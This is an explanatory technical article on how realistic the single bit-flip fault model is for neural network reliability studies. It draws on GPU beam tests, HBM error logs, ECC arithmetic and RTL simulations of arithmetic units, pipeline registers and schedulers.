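# How realistic the bit-flip fault model is for studies of neural network reliability

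## What the bit-flip model assumes and how software injects it

Computer chips occasionally get a calculation wrong. Radiation can disturb a memory cell, and an ageing transistor can switch too late for the circuit around it. In a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of multiplications and additions, the error may cause a wrong label on a picture or a wrong word in a sentence. Often it has no visible effect, because networks tolerate many small errors. Engineers who put networks into cars, satellites and data centres want to know how often each outcome occurs.

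Real faults are rare, so researchers introduce them deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure, a failure as a departure from correct service, and fault injection as the deliberate introduction of faults to see how a system behaves. The usual method for neural networks requires few resources. The researcher picks a number that the program can access, inverts one of its bits and lets the program finish.

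That inverted bit stands in for whatever a faulty chip would have done. The substitution depends on a fault model, which specifies where a fault strikes, which values change, how they change and for how long. Meta (2024) describes a measure of how vulnerable a network's parameters are and notes that the calculation is the same for every hardware fault model, with only the injection step changing. The measured resilience is therefore always resilience to the assumed faults.

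### Where a chip can fail, and for how long

Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Their weights, the numbers learned in training, are stored in DRAM, the large memory outside the processor's circuitry. On the processor, caches keep copies of recently used data, and register files hold the numbers that running threads are working on. Flip-flops are one-bit stores located throughout the logic and updated on clock ticks. Rows of them, called pipeline registers, carry intermediate results from one stage of the processor to the next. Arithmetic units add and multiply. Schedulers and control logic select which instruction runs next and which threads execute it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, they handle threads in groups of 32 called warps.

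A program can read and write DRAM and registers, but it cannot address a pipeline flip-flop or an entry in the scheduler. This limit is the source of much of the doubt about whether bit flips injected by software are realistic.

"Main memory" usually means DRAM, but the GPU reliability literature uses "main memory structures" to mean caches and register files. Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) use the phrase in this second sense in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, when they accept single and double bit flips as a possibly accurate model for such structures. Their judgement is therefore not about DRAM.

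Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault occurs once and leaves the circuit undamaged. An intermittent fault comes and goes, for instance with temperature, workload or supply voltage, and a permanent fault remains. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, attribute intermittent and permanent faults to ageing parts and manufacturing defects, and describe silent errors from transient faults as comparatively rare at ground level. Meta (2025) also names silicon defects as a frequent cause of silent errors in its fleet. Bit-flip studies, however, mostly assume transient faults caused by particle strikes.

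### From a fault to a failure rate

A fault that leaves the output unchanged is masked. A fault that makes the program crash, hang or report an error that nobody can correct causes a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). If the program finishes normally but delivers a wrong result, the fault has caused silent data corruption (SDC), which worries people most because nothing prompts them to check.

Studies define a wrong output differently. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a change in any token, the word or word fragment that a language model emits at each step. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers and counts a fault as critical only when the top label changes. Under the token rule, a language model that writes "large" instead of "big" has suffered a silent data corruption (SDC), though the change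 would hardly matter to a reader. The term "critical error" is best kept for an SDC that changes the network's decision.

The vulnerability factor is the probability that a fault, once it has occurred at a given level, changes the program's output. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide it into two parts. Their architectural vulnerability factor is the probability that a hardware fault becomes visible to software, and their program vulnerability factor is the probability that the visible error then reaches the output. Software injection measures only the program vulnerability factor, because it starts with an error that is already visible.

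Neither factor says how often faults occur. For that, engineers use failures in time, or FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. As Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *TensorFI*, explain, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows a system at most 10 FIT at its strictest grade. The two kinds of number combine by multiplication:

failure rate = sum over the chip's parts of (fault rate of the part × vulnerability factor of the part)

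Suppose a part suffers 1,000 faults in a billion hours and an injection study puts its vulnerability factor at 1 percent. The part then contributes 10 FIT, exactly the limit. If the true factor is 1.5 percent, because real faults do more harm than the injected ones did, the part contributes 15 FIT and the system fails the standard. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between how often a device fails and how accurate a network remains after an error. Injection can measure only accuracy. The fault rate of each part must come from the manufacturer's private data or from tests in a particle beam.

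### Inside an injector

Several widely used tools work on tensors, the arrays of numbers that one layer of a network hands to the next. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI*, built theirs on "hooks", a feature of the PyTorch programming library that lets outside code alter a layer's output while the network runs. A typical trial goes like this:

1. The researcher runs the network on an input without any fault and keeps the answer. This is the golden run.
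2. The tool draws a layer, one element of that layer's output (an activation) and one bit of that element.
3. The network runs again on the same input. When the chosen layer finishes, the hook inverts the bit and passes the altered tensor on.
4. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researcher compares the final answer with the golden run.

To inject a fault into a weight, the tool changes the stored number before the run begins. Each trial gives only one outcome, so estimating an error rate takes many trials. Mahmoud and colleagues ran more than 107 million trials on six image classifiers, flipping one bit per trial, and a little under 1 percent of the flips changed the top label.

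TensorFI does the same job for Google's TensorFlow library. It makes a copy of the network's graph of operations in which the operations can corrupt their own outputs. Besides flipping a single bit, a user can zero an operator's whole output, replace one element or all of them with random values, or flip a bit in every element. Ares (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) was built for the Keras library. The researcher sets a bit error rate, and Ares draws the faulty bits uniformly at random from the weights, activations or hidden states, so one trial can contain many flips.

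*NVBitFI* (Tsai, Hari and colleagues, 2021) works at the lower level of machine instructions and injects faults into GPU programs as they run, without needing their source code. It first lists the instructions a program executes, then picks one at random and flips a bit in its result while the program runs on a real GPU. Registers hold memory addresses as well as data, so a flip at this level can crash the program. Chai and colleagues used an extended version on six small language models and found that a single flip caused an abnormal outcome, including crashes, in an average of 21.7 percent of runs. More than nine in ten of the detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) came from causes such as out-of-range addresses and illegal operands, and a tool that changes only weights and activations cannot reproduce crashes of that kind.

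Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a run would differ from the golden run even without a fault. Huang, Di and Li (2026) avoided this in *Not All Errors Are Equal* by making their models always take the highest-scoring token. Across three models and thirteen tasks, one flip per run lowered average accuracy by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice questions and about 5 points on tasks where the model writes out an answer.

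### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much harm a flip does depends first on which bit it hits. The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, spends one bit on the sign, eight on an exponent and 23 on a fraction. For ordinary values the stored number equals

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has sign 0, fraction 0 and exponent 126, which in binary is 01111110. Inverting a single bit gives:

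| Bit inverted | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| 31, the sign | −0.5 |
| 30, the top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 29, the next exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 23, the lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 22, the top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 0, the lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Only one of these flips produces an extremely large number. Chai and colleagues observed the same jump in a running language model, where a flip changed a register's value from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷ and the error spread to the output. When they injected flips at chosen bit positions, flips in bits 0 to 12 caused SDC in fewer than 1 percent of runs, while flips in bit 30 caused it in 23.4 percent of runs for the GPT2 models and 24.2 percent for Llama 3.2.

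The effect of a flip also depends on the value already stored. Inverting the top exponent bit of 1.0 gives infinity, while inverting the same bit of 2.0 gives zero, which may barely affect the network's output. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) use this in *TreeFI* to reduce the number of injections. They sort each layer's values into ranges that respond similarly to a given flip, and run most of the trials on ranges that are common and hard to predict. They needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method.

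A resilience figure means little unless the number format is known, because the format determines how far a flip can move a value. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and flipping its top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. BF16 is also 16 bits long, but it keeps all eight exponent bits of FP32 and has only seven fraction bits, so flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, as in FP32. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the BF16 inputs of matrix multiplications during training, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the model's error. FP8 has two common layouts, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 128 in the one with four exponent bits and into 32,768 in the one with five. INT8 has no exponent and stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which a scale factor converts into a real value. The worst flip moves the stored number by 128 steps, about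 half its range.

### Four assumptions in one flip

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the *MRFI* injector from separate modules, including a selector that determines where the error goes and an error model that determines how the value there changes. They also say that the link between flips in neurons and faults in real hardware remains unclear. This separation of location from effect is a good starting point for analysing the bit-flip model, though duration and probability also need to be considered separately.

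The model places the fault in a value that software can reach. A bit flip in a weight reasonably represents a fault in a memory cell, and researchers commonly use bit flips in activations to represent all faults that occur during computation. However, a fault that makes a scheduler run the wrong threads has no obvious counterpart among these values.

The bit-flip model assumes that a fault changes one bit of one value and leaves every other value correct. Critics attack this assumption more often than any other, because a fault inside a computing core can corrupt many bits or many values at once.

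*Duration.* Chen and colleagues explicitly make the usual assumption that a fault would not reappear if the same operation ran again. In practice, choosing where to inject a flip can also determine how long the error lasts, even if nobody intended it to. A flipped activation corrupts one pass through the network, while a flipped weight stays wrong for the whole answer. In the language-model experiments of *Not All Errors Are Equal*, average accuracy on a set of programming problems was 42.4 percent without faults. When flips occurred while the model was reading the prompt, accuracy fell to 40.2 percent for flips in activations and 38.2 percent for flips in weights.

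Most campaigns treat every bit, element or instruction as equally likely to be hit and draw uniformly at random. A uniform draw over 32 bits selects bit 30 once in 32 trials on average, so with an SDC rate of 24.2 percent, that bit adds about 0.76 percentage points to the overall figure for Llama 3.2. A typical low-order bit adds less than a hundredth of a point. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how often real faults reach bit 30, which software injection cannot measure.

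Any of these assumptions can be wrong while the others hold. A study might model the pattern of flipped bits correctly but not how long the fault lasts, or inject faults into the right part of the chip with the wrong probability.

### Which bit, at which level

Much of the argument about realism comes from using "bit flip" for events at different levels of the machine. A particle that upsets a memory cell inverts a stored bit. If a program reads that cell before the error is corrected, it receives a value with one wrong bit, just as it would from a flip injected in software. A particle that hits a flip-flop hidden from software also inverts one bit, but that bit passes through logic before it can affect any value the program can read. Tonetto and colleagues point out that one flipped register can therefore produce several wrong outputs.

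A single bit flip can accurately model a fault in a flip-flop even if it poorly models the resulting error in the arithmetic unit's output. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues inject single transient faults into simulated hardware, but they criticise other researchers for flipping single bits in software. "Software-level bit flip" is a clearer name for inverting one bit of a value that software can access.

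Software can inject faults at several levels between the transistor and the tensor. Gate-level simulation represents individual logic gates and wires. Register-transfer level (RTL) simulation represents flip-flops and the logic between them. Microarchitectural simulators model larger blocks such as caches and pipelines, and may model a scheduler's behaviour but not its circuit. Instruction-level tools such as NVBitFI run on real chips but can only alter state that instructions can access. Tensor-level tools are the furthest removed from the hardware. Altenbernd and colleagues rejected RTL simulation because it was too slow for training language models, and tensor-level flips because they spread unrealistically. They instead flipped bits in the input registers of individual instructions.

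### Why researchers still flip single bits

The simple model remains common. Bires and colleagues call the single-bit flip standard in software reliability studies and say that their work does not evaluate its realism. *Not All Errors Are Equal* uses one flip per trial for its main results and covers multi-bit faults in a side study. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a method for partitioning networks to run on small devices, picks elements of a weight or activation tensor with a set probability and corrupts them as 16-bit integers. The options for which bits to corrupt are low-order, higher-order, sign and random.

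Speed is a major reason to inject faults in software. Mahmoud and colleagues found that PyTorchFI added less than 10 milliseconds to a run, and they reported that high-level models are four to six orders of magnitude faster than low-level ones. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimated that register-transfer-level (RTL) injection into the scheduler alone would take more than 720 hours on a 12-node server for LeNet, a very small image classifier. Running millions of trials on a modern network would be infeasible at that speed.

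Huang, Di and Li also defend the single-bit-flip model on the grounds that one flipped bit is the smallest disturbance available for studying how errors spread. This is a fair reason to use the model to compare layers, but a weaker reason to trust its predicted failure rates, because failure rates depend on how large the real disturbances are.

Speed is now a weaker reason to choose software injection when researchers have the hardware description. For a systolic array, a grid of small multiplying units that pass numbers to their neighbours, Tonetto and colleagues simulate at RTL only the part of the computation where the fault occurs and run everything else in ordinary software. Their trials took on average 6 percent longer than software injection. They could do this because the array they studied, Gemmini, has an open design. Manufacturers do not publish the internals of current GPUs, and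 the open RTL model that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used follows the G80, an NVIDIA design from 2006. Software injection needs no hardware model, so a team can start testing a network before anyone has chosen the chip.

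## Faults in memory cells and what error correction leaves behind

A DRAM cell holds one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Caches and register files use SRAM, whose cells hold a bit as the state of a small loop of transistors. A neutron from the atmosphere that hits the silicon can free enough charge to flip the bit in either kind of cell, and the bit stays flipped until the next write.

When a particle strikes a memory cell, no arithmetic takes place before the program reads the value, so the program receives exactly the error that the particle caused. For this reason, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues left caches and register files out of their hardware simulation. They also assume that chips in demanding uses protect those memories. The software-level bit flip should be more accurate for memory than for any other part of a chip, and several groups have measured how accurate it is.

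### Particle strikes, measured in a beam

An accelerator's neutron beam can expose a chip within hours to as many neutrons as it would meet in many years of ordinary use. In *Measuring the Radiation Reliability of SRAM Structures in GPUs Designed for HPC*, Rech, Carro and colleagues (2014) put two NVIDIA GPUs, the C2050 and the newer K20, in such a beam at Los Alamos with their error correction switched off. Their program filled the level-2 cache or the registers with a known pattern, waited, and read everything back. They kept each exposure short enough that two neutrons were unlikely to cause errors in the same test, so several wrong bits in one test probably came from a single neutron.

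No neutron flipped more than two bits in the same row of memory. In the K20's registers, a neutron that upset several cells more often hit cells in different words. A neural network would then have several numbers with one wrong bit each. A fault-injection campaign with one flip per trial omits this case, though a software tool could easily inject it.

In the K20's level-2 cache, a stored 0 was about 40 percent more likely to flip than a stored 1, but the registers showed no clear difference. Rech and colleagues recommend that fault simulators use separate probabilities for the two directions. The top exponent bit of a typical small weight is 0, so treating both directions as equally likely slightly understates the risk to weights in such a cache.

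These chips had 40- and 28-nanometre transistors, much larger than today's. The K20, which had the smaller transistors, had more double flips in its registers. The two-bit ceiling may therefore not hold for current GPUs.

The main memory of a data-centre GPU is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies joined by vertical wires. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports a beam test of second-generation HBM (HBM2). About 74 percent of the upsets changed one bit in a memory access, about 23 percent changed several bits of the same byte, and roughly 3 percent changed more than three bits across more than one byte. The multi-bit errors clustered in patterns that followed the memory's physical structure.

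By these figures, a single bit flip is the right pattern for about three in four upsets. The exceptions can also be harmful. In the BF16 format, the upper byte contains the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits, so an error confined to that byte can change several exponent bits at once.

The beam also did lasting damage to some cells, which then failed intermittently, and the researchers had to filter out those errors as an artefact of the test. Many cells in memories in ordinary service also fail intermittently, but from other causes.

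### What memories do in service

*Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyses more than two years of error logs from over 60,000 HBM2 chips in nineteen data centres. The hardware corrected about 466 million logged errors, all from 10,817 memory addresses on 808 chips, an average of about 43,000 errors per address. Particles do not strike the same spot that often, so most of these errors must come from defects that persist or keep returning. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes permanent and intermittent faults as increasingly overshadowing transient ones in modern DRAM.

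A DRAM chip consists of banks, each of them a grid of rows and columns. Wu and colleagues sorted the 1,430 banks that had errors by where in the grid the errors lay:

| Location of the errors | Share of faulty banks |
|---|---|
| One row-and-column address | 50.0% |
| Two unrelated addresses | 4.7% |
| Wholly or mostly in particular columns | 29.2% |
| Wholly or mostly in particular rows | 5.0% |
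| No regular pattern | 11.1% |

Wu and colleagues call each address a "cell", but an address in these logs evidently covers several bits. Among banks whose only errors were uncorrectable ones that struck during operation, 47.6 percent had all of them at one address, and a single wrong bit would have been correctable. The top line of the table is therefore not the share of single-bit faults. The table shows how far faults spread across a bank, but gives much less information about how many bits are wrong in one read.

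Kim and colleagues explain that a column fault usually flips one bit per access, while a row fault can corrupt several because the cells in a row share driver circuits. A column fault therefore gives a network many numbers with one wrong bit each. Earlier studies of conventional DRAM had found mostly row faults. Wu and colleagues suspect that HBM differs because of failures in the vertical wires between its dies.

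Memory errors are spread unevenly across chips, which average rates do not show. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, compare a mean of 35 errors per month for an HBM2 die with 0.07 for a DDR4 device, the ordinary server memory of the same period. The HBM2 rate is about 500 times higher, but they caution that the platforms and workloads differed. The HBM2 figure also comes from a fleet in which only about 1.3 percent of the chips had any correctable errors, so it is a poor estimate for a typical die.

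Logs from newer GPUs have the same problem. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 10,693 NVIDIA A100 GPUs over 67.77 million device-hours in three supercomputers, including Delta at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, an early version of *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted over 38,000 memory errors on Delta that the GPUs had failed to confine to the affected program. A single GPU produced 99 percent of them, and most occurred while operators were still testing the machine. An injection campaign that applied the average error rate to every GPU would set the rate far too low for the faulty GPU and too high for the hundreds of good ones.

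SRAM can have permanently weak cells too, particularly at the low supply voltages that designers of small accelerators use to save power. Manufacturing leaves transistors slightly mismatched, and below a certain voltage the worst-matched cells no longer hold or return their bits reliably. At a given voltage and temperature, largely the same cells fail each time, and lowering the voltage further makes more cells fail. It also makes particles more likely to flip bits in the other cells.

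The Ares injector draws faulty bits uniformly at random, which imitates the scattered positions of these weak cells reasonably well. But if it draws new positions for every run, the resulting accuracy is an average over many hypothetical chips. In a real chip, the weak cells stay in the same places. If one of them holds the top exponent bit of an important weight, that chip gives poor answers on input after input, even when the average accuracy is high.

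Software can also cause flips. In the effect called Rowhammer, repeated accesses to one DRAM row disturb bits in neighbouring rows. *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* (2026) reports that this disturbance is common across real HBM2 stacks.

### How error correction works

Most of the errors in these logs never reached a program. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits alongside the data, and the memory controller uses them on every read to repair or report errors. The most common type, single-error correction, double-error detection (SEC-DED), corrects any one wrong bit in a word and detects any two.

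A small version protects the four data bits 1011 with four check bits. The data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. The check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 make the number of 1s even in three overlapping groups:

- group A, worth 1, covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group B, worth 2, covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group C, worth 4, covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The check bit in position 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole word even, so the memory stores 01100110. On a read, the circuit counts the 1s in each group again and adds up the worth of every group whose count has become odd. If a single bit in positions 1 to 7 has flipped, the sum is its position.

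| Flipped positions | Groups now odd | Whole word | What the circuit does | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | A and C: 1 + 4 = 5 | Odd | Inverts position 5 | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | A and B: 1 + 2 = 3 | Even | Reports an error | None |
| 1, 3 and 5 | A, B and C: 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | Odd | Inverts position 7 | 0110 |

Two flips leave the whole word even but make at least one group odd. A single flip cannot do that, so the circuit reports an error it cannot repair. Three flips make the whole word odd, just as one flip would, and in this small code they always corrupt the data silently. In the last row, the circuit inverts a correct bit, and the program receives data with three of its four bits wrong while the log records a successful repair.

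In longer codes, fewer triple flips look like single flips, depending on how many check results the code leaves unused. A standard DDR4 server module has 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. Of the 128 check results that indicate an odd number of flips, 72 correspond to single flips, one for each bit in the word. A random triple flip therefore produces the same check result as a single flip about 56 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues cite a measured rate of about 55 percent for a system of this general type.

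They also describe how two layers of correction can interfere. Many DRAM chips now correct single-bit errors internally before the data leave the chip. When two bits are wrong, this inner layer flips a third bit in about 45 percent of cases, which turns an error that the outer layer would have detected into one that it may miss.

GPUs with HBM typically have 16 check bits for every 256 data bits. Only 272 of the 65,536 possible check results correspond to a single flipped bit, and Ko and colleagues report a detection rate of about 99.6 percent for errors of more than two bits.

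### What gets past it

ECC is most effective against the fault that the single-flip model describes. If a particle inverts one bit of a weight in protected memory, the controller corrects the bit on the next read, and the network never receives a wrong value. A study that flips one bit of one weight and applies the result to a GPU with working ECC has therefore simulated an error that the hardware would have corrected.

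The memory faults that remain after error correction involve several bits. Kim and colleagues report that most DDR5 errors stay within 16 bits of an access, because two neighbouring blocks of cells share a driver circuit and each contributes eight bits. The third generation of HBM can repair an aligned group of 16 bits inside the chip. Ko and colleagues point out that one of its row drivers typically serves 32 bits, so a single broken driver affects more bits than the chip can repair. The internal correction also cannot repair faults in the vertical wires or in the input and output circuits.

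A fault model for these cases would corrupt an aligned block of 16 or 32 bits. A single flip at a random position in a BF16 weight of 0.5 makes the weight enormous only if it hits the top exponent bit, which has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6 percent). If a fault instead replaces all 16 bits with random values, the chance that the result exceeds 1,000 in magnitude or is not finite is about 46 percent. Injecting only single flips would therefore greatly understate the harm such a fault does to an unprotected network.

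In a protected memory, however, the usual result is an error report. Ko and colleagues calculated that conventional protection reports 99.996 percent of faults of up to 32 bits as uncorrectable and lets about 0.001 percent through silently. On large machines, these errors mostly interrupt jobs. During 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, uncorrectable memory errors stopped the job 72 times, which is once every 18 hours, or about 3,400 failures per billion GPU-hours. A bit-flip campaign that measures accuracy does not capture these events, because a stopped job produces no answer to score.

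Wrong answers that ECC does not stop come largely from parts of the chip that have no check bits, such as the arithmetic units, the schedulers and the pipeline registers between them. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes an experiment that irradiated only the processor chip of an NVIDIA K40, with ECC active on the register files, shared memory, caches and DRAM. Wrong values still appeared in the registers where instructions write their results. Some had one wrong bit, others had two or more, and some errors extended across the threads of a warp. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that ECC can cut the overall error rate tenfold without reducing the critical errors that come from unprotected units.

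Single flips in stored values remain a sensible model for hardware without ECC, and for estimating how much ECC helps. To estimate that benefit, Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the BF16 weights and activations of three networks at a range of error rates, with 100 trials at each rate. The image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy at error rates up to one wrong bit in a billion. Two small Llama language models already lost accuracy at one in ten billion, and at one in a billion they did no better than guessing in most or all trials.

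Part of that gap arises because, at equal bit error rates, a larger computation receives more faults. The smaller language model has about a billion weights, but its evaluation produced about 156 billion activations, so a bit error rate of one in a billion means roughly 2,500 flips per trial. When the flips were confined to the top exponent bit and averaged about 1.5 per trial, 10 of 100 trials ended with accuracy near guessing. This result is a better measure of the damage a few bad flips can do, and it is a strong argument for keeping ECC on.

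### A stuck bit in a register and a stuck bit in a weight

The choice of which value to corrupt can mislead, even when a flip has the right number of bits and strikes the right kind of cell. *Evaluating the impact of Permanent Faults in a GPU running a Deep Neural Network* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) compared a single bit stuck at 0 or 1 in a network weight with the same fault in the register file of an RTX 3060 Ti GPU.

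They tested four image classifiers. LeNet read handwritten digits, AlexNet and Darknet19 sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and VGG-16 sorted small pictures into ten. To imitate a broken register, they adapted NVBitFI, the instruction-level injector, to force the chosen bit to its stuck value after every instruction that writes to the chosen register. The fault belongs to a physical slot in the processor, so it affects each new thread that occupies the slot.

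A fault counted as critical if it lowered the network's accuracy on the test images, even by one image. Excluding faults that crashed or hung the program, at most 7 percent of stuck bits in weights were critical for any of the four networks, compared with up to 64 percent of stuck bits in registers, the share for AlexNet. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues concluded that injecting faults into network parameters generally gives optimistic results.

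The reason is that a GPU register may hold a thread's index, then a memory address, then a partial sum, all within one run, and a stuck bit can corrupt each of them in turn. A wrong address often crashes the program, but a wrong thread index can make a thread work on the wrong data and finish normally. A flipped or stuck bit in a weight can't do this, because it changes only the products that involve that weight, which is one of tens of millions in AlexNet.

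The value of the stuck bit also made a large difference. For AlexNet, sticking exponent bits 25 to 30 of an FP32 number at 1 lowered accuracy by up to 68 percent on average, while bits stuck at 0 never lowered it by more than 9 percent. This difference matches the earlier arithmetic for exponent bits.

The 64 percent figure leaves out faults that crashed or hung the program, and it appears to come from the campaign on the first ten registers of each thread, which the networks use most. Up to 60 percent of the faults in that campaign caused a crash or hang, so if AlexNet was near that figure, its critical faults made up about a quarter of all those injected. A separate campaign covered every register of one thread and included crashes in the total. There, critical faults came to nearly 20 percent for AlexNet and no more than 10 percent for the other three networks. The weight-level result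 is clearly too favourable for AlexNet by either measure. For the other networks, the gap between the weight-level and register-level results depends heavily on which registers the researcher picks.

The injected faults also bypass any ECC. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have protected their register files with ECC since the C2050, and this hardware would correct a single stuck bit at every read. The comparison therefore applies to GPUs without that protection.

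## One transient fault inside a GPU core: arithmetic units, pipeline registers and scheduler

A few extra bits per word are enough to check a memory, because it should return exactly the bits that the program stored. The check bits of a multiplier's inputs do not carry over to the product, so checking arithmetic takes extra circuits or repeated work. *TensorDynamic* (Jia, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the compute pipelines of GPUs as largely unprotected, even where ECC covers the memories on the chip.

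A fault in these circuits usually does not reach the program as a simple bit flip, because the rest of the calculation uses the wrong bit and the result may differ from the correct one in several bits or in none.

### One wrong bit inside a multiplier

A circuit can multiply 13 by 11 the way a person does long multiplication. Since 11 is 1 + 2 + 8, it adds three partial products, 13, 26 and 104, and gets 143. Suppose a particle inverts the bit worth 4 in the second partial product just before the addition. That bit is 0 in 26 (11010 in binary), so inverting it turns 26 into 30, and the sum becomes 147.

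| | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct product | 143 | 10001111 |
| After a flip of the bit worth 4 in a partial product | 147 | 10010011 |
| After a flip of the bit worth 4 in the finished product | 139 | 10001011 |

One wrong bit inside the multiplier has produced three wrong bits in the output. The fault added 4 to the correct product, 143. The bits worth 4 and 8 were already 1, so carrying cleared both and set the bit worth 16, giving 147. A software injector that flips one bit of the finished product cannot turn 143 into 147.

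The answer is still off by less than 3 percent. In an 8-bit number, an error of 1 that turns 127 into 128 changes all eight bits, so the number of wrong bits is a poor guide to the size of the error.

Some faults in an arithmetic unit look like software-level bit flips. Chang, Lym and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating and Accelerating High-Fidelity Error Injection for HPC*, sort arithmetic-unit faults by where they strike. A fault in the register that holds the finished result gives a result with one wrong bit. A fault in an input register has the same effect as flipping one input bit in software before running the operation. Only faults in the logic and registers between the input and result registers have no simple software counterpart.

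Many of those faults disappear before they reach the output. If a wrong bit enters an AND gate whose other input is 0, the gate still outputs 0. In the units that Chang and colleagues simulated, the average share of faults removed by such masking ranged from 9 percent in the logic of an integer multiplier to 54 percent in the internal registers of a divider.

### 1.7 million faults in a simulated GPU

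Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues studied how the surviving faults appear in a program's execution on a GPU. They used FlexGripPlus, the open RTL model of NVIDIA's old G80 design, and injected faults into the parts of the core that do the computing, not the memories. The parts they targeted contained about 84 percent of the non-memory flip-flops used by the instructions they tested.

Simulating whole programs at this level would have taken decades, so they tested machine instructions one at a time. They chose twelve:

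- addition, multiplication and combined multiply-add, each for floating-point numbers and for integers
- sine and exponential
- loading from memory and storing to it
- branching, and the comparison that sets a register for a branch

These twelve instructions account for more than 70 percent of the instructions that common GPU programs execute. Each test ran 64 threads (two warps), all executing the same instruction without exchanging data. In each run, the simulator injected one transient fault at one place in the circuit.

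The effect of a fault can depend on the numbers in the calculation, so the study tested arithmetic instructions with inputs from three ranges: around 0.000007, from 1.8 to 59.4, and in the billions. With four sets of values per range, the study ran 144 campaigns of more than 12,000 faults each, or over 1.7 million faults in total. One campaign on the scheduler took eight hours on the study's server.

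Faults in the arithmetic units mostly caused silent data corruption (SDC), while faults in the pipeline registers mostly caused crashes and hangs. A small group of pipeline registers caused the crashes. About 84 percent of the pipeline registers hold operands for individual cores, and the rest hold control signals. The probability that a pipeline fault caused a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) was 0.3 percent during floating-point instructions, 2 percent during integer instructions and 10 percent during loads, stores and branches, where a wrong bit can easily produce a wrong address or jump.

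Floating-point units had a lower vulnerability factor than integer units, but they have about three times as many flip-flops. The larger size gives a fault more places to land where it does no harm, but it also exposes the unit to more faults. Taking both size and vulnerability into account, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues expect the arithmetic units to cause most SDCs and the pipeline to cause most DUEs.

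### How far one fault spreads

The simulation also recorded how many threads of a warp gave wrong results:

| Part of the core | Flip-flops | Wrong threads per warp, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point units | 4,451 | 1 |
| Integer units | 1,542 | 1 |
| Special-function units and their controller | 3,421 | 8 |
| Pipeline registers | 10,949 | 18 |
| Scheduler | 3,358 | 28 |

The differences follow from how the threads share the hardware. Each active thread has its own adder and multiplier, so a fault there corrupts one result. For sines and exponentials, the threads share only two special-function units. The errors that spread from these units came from their controller, which has just 190 flip-flops.

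In the pipeline, faults in the control registers again cause the errors that affect many threads. The simulated core processes a warp in four groups of eight threads, and some control signals keep their value until the next warp arrives. A wrong signal therefore affects two of the four groups on average.

The scheduler keeps a record of which threads in a warp are active. If a fault changes that record, threads that should run do nothing, or threads that should be idle run. The program then finishes normally, but the results from most of a warp are wrong or missing.

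The averages for the scheduler and pipeline probably leave out errors that stayed within one thread, so they are best read as the number of threads an error typically affects once it has spread. A warp has 32 threads, so the scheduler could average 28 threads per error over all its errors only if at least 87 percent of them affected more than one thread. But Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put that share at "more than 60%" for integer and floating-point instructions.

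A campaign that flips one value per trial omits all of these wider errors. An injector could easily corrupt 28 threads at once, but researchers can't determine from software alone whether to corrupt 28 threads or 2, or whether the threads should belong to the same warp.

### How large the errors are

In the large majority of wrong results, about 24 of the 32 bits were wrong, in no clear pattern. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore examined the relative error, which is the difference between the wrong and the correct result divided by the correct result. The relative errors clustered around one or two peaks, whose position depended on the instruction, the input range and the part of the core that the fault hit. In fewer than 0.05 percent of wrong results, the difference was more than 100 times the correct result.

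Flipping a random number of random bits would therefore be unrealistic as well, because it would produce huge errors far too often.

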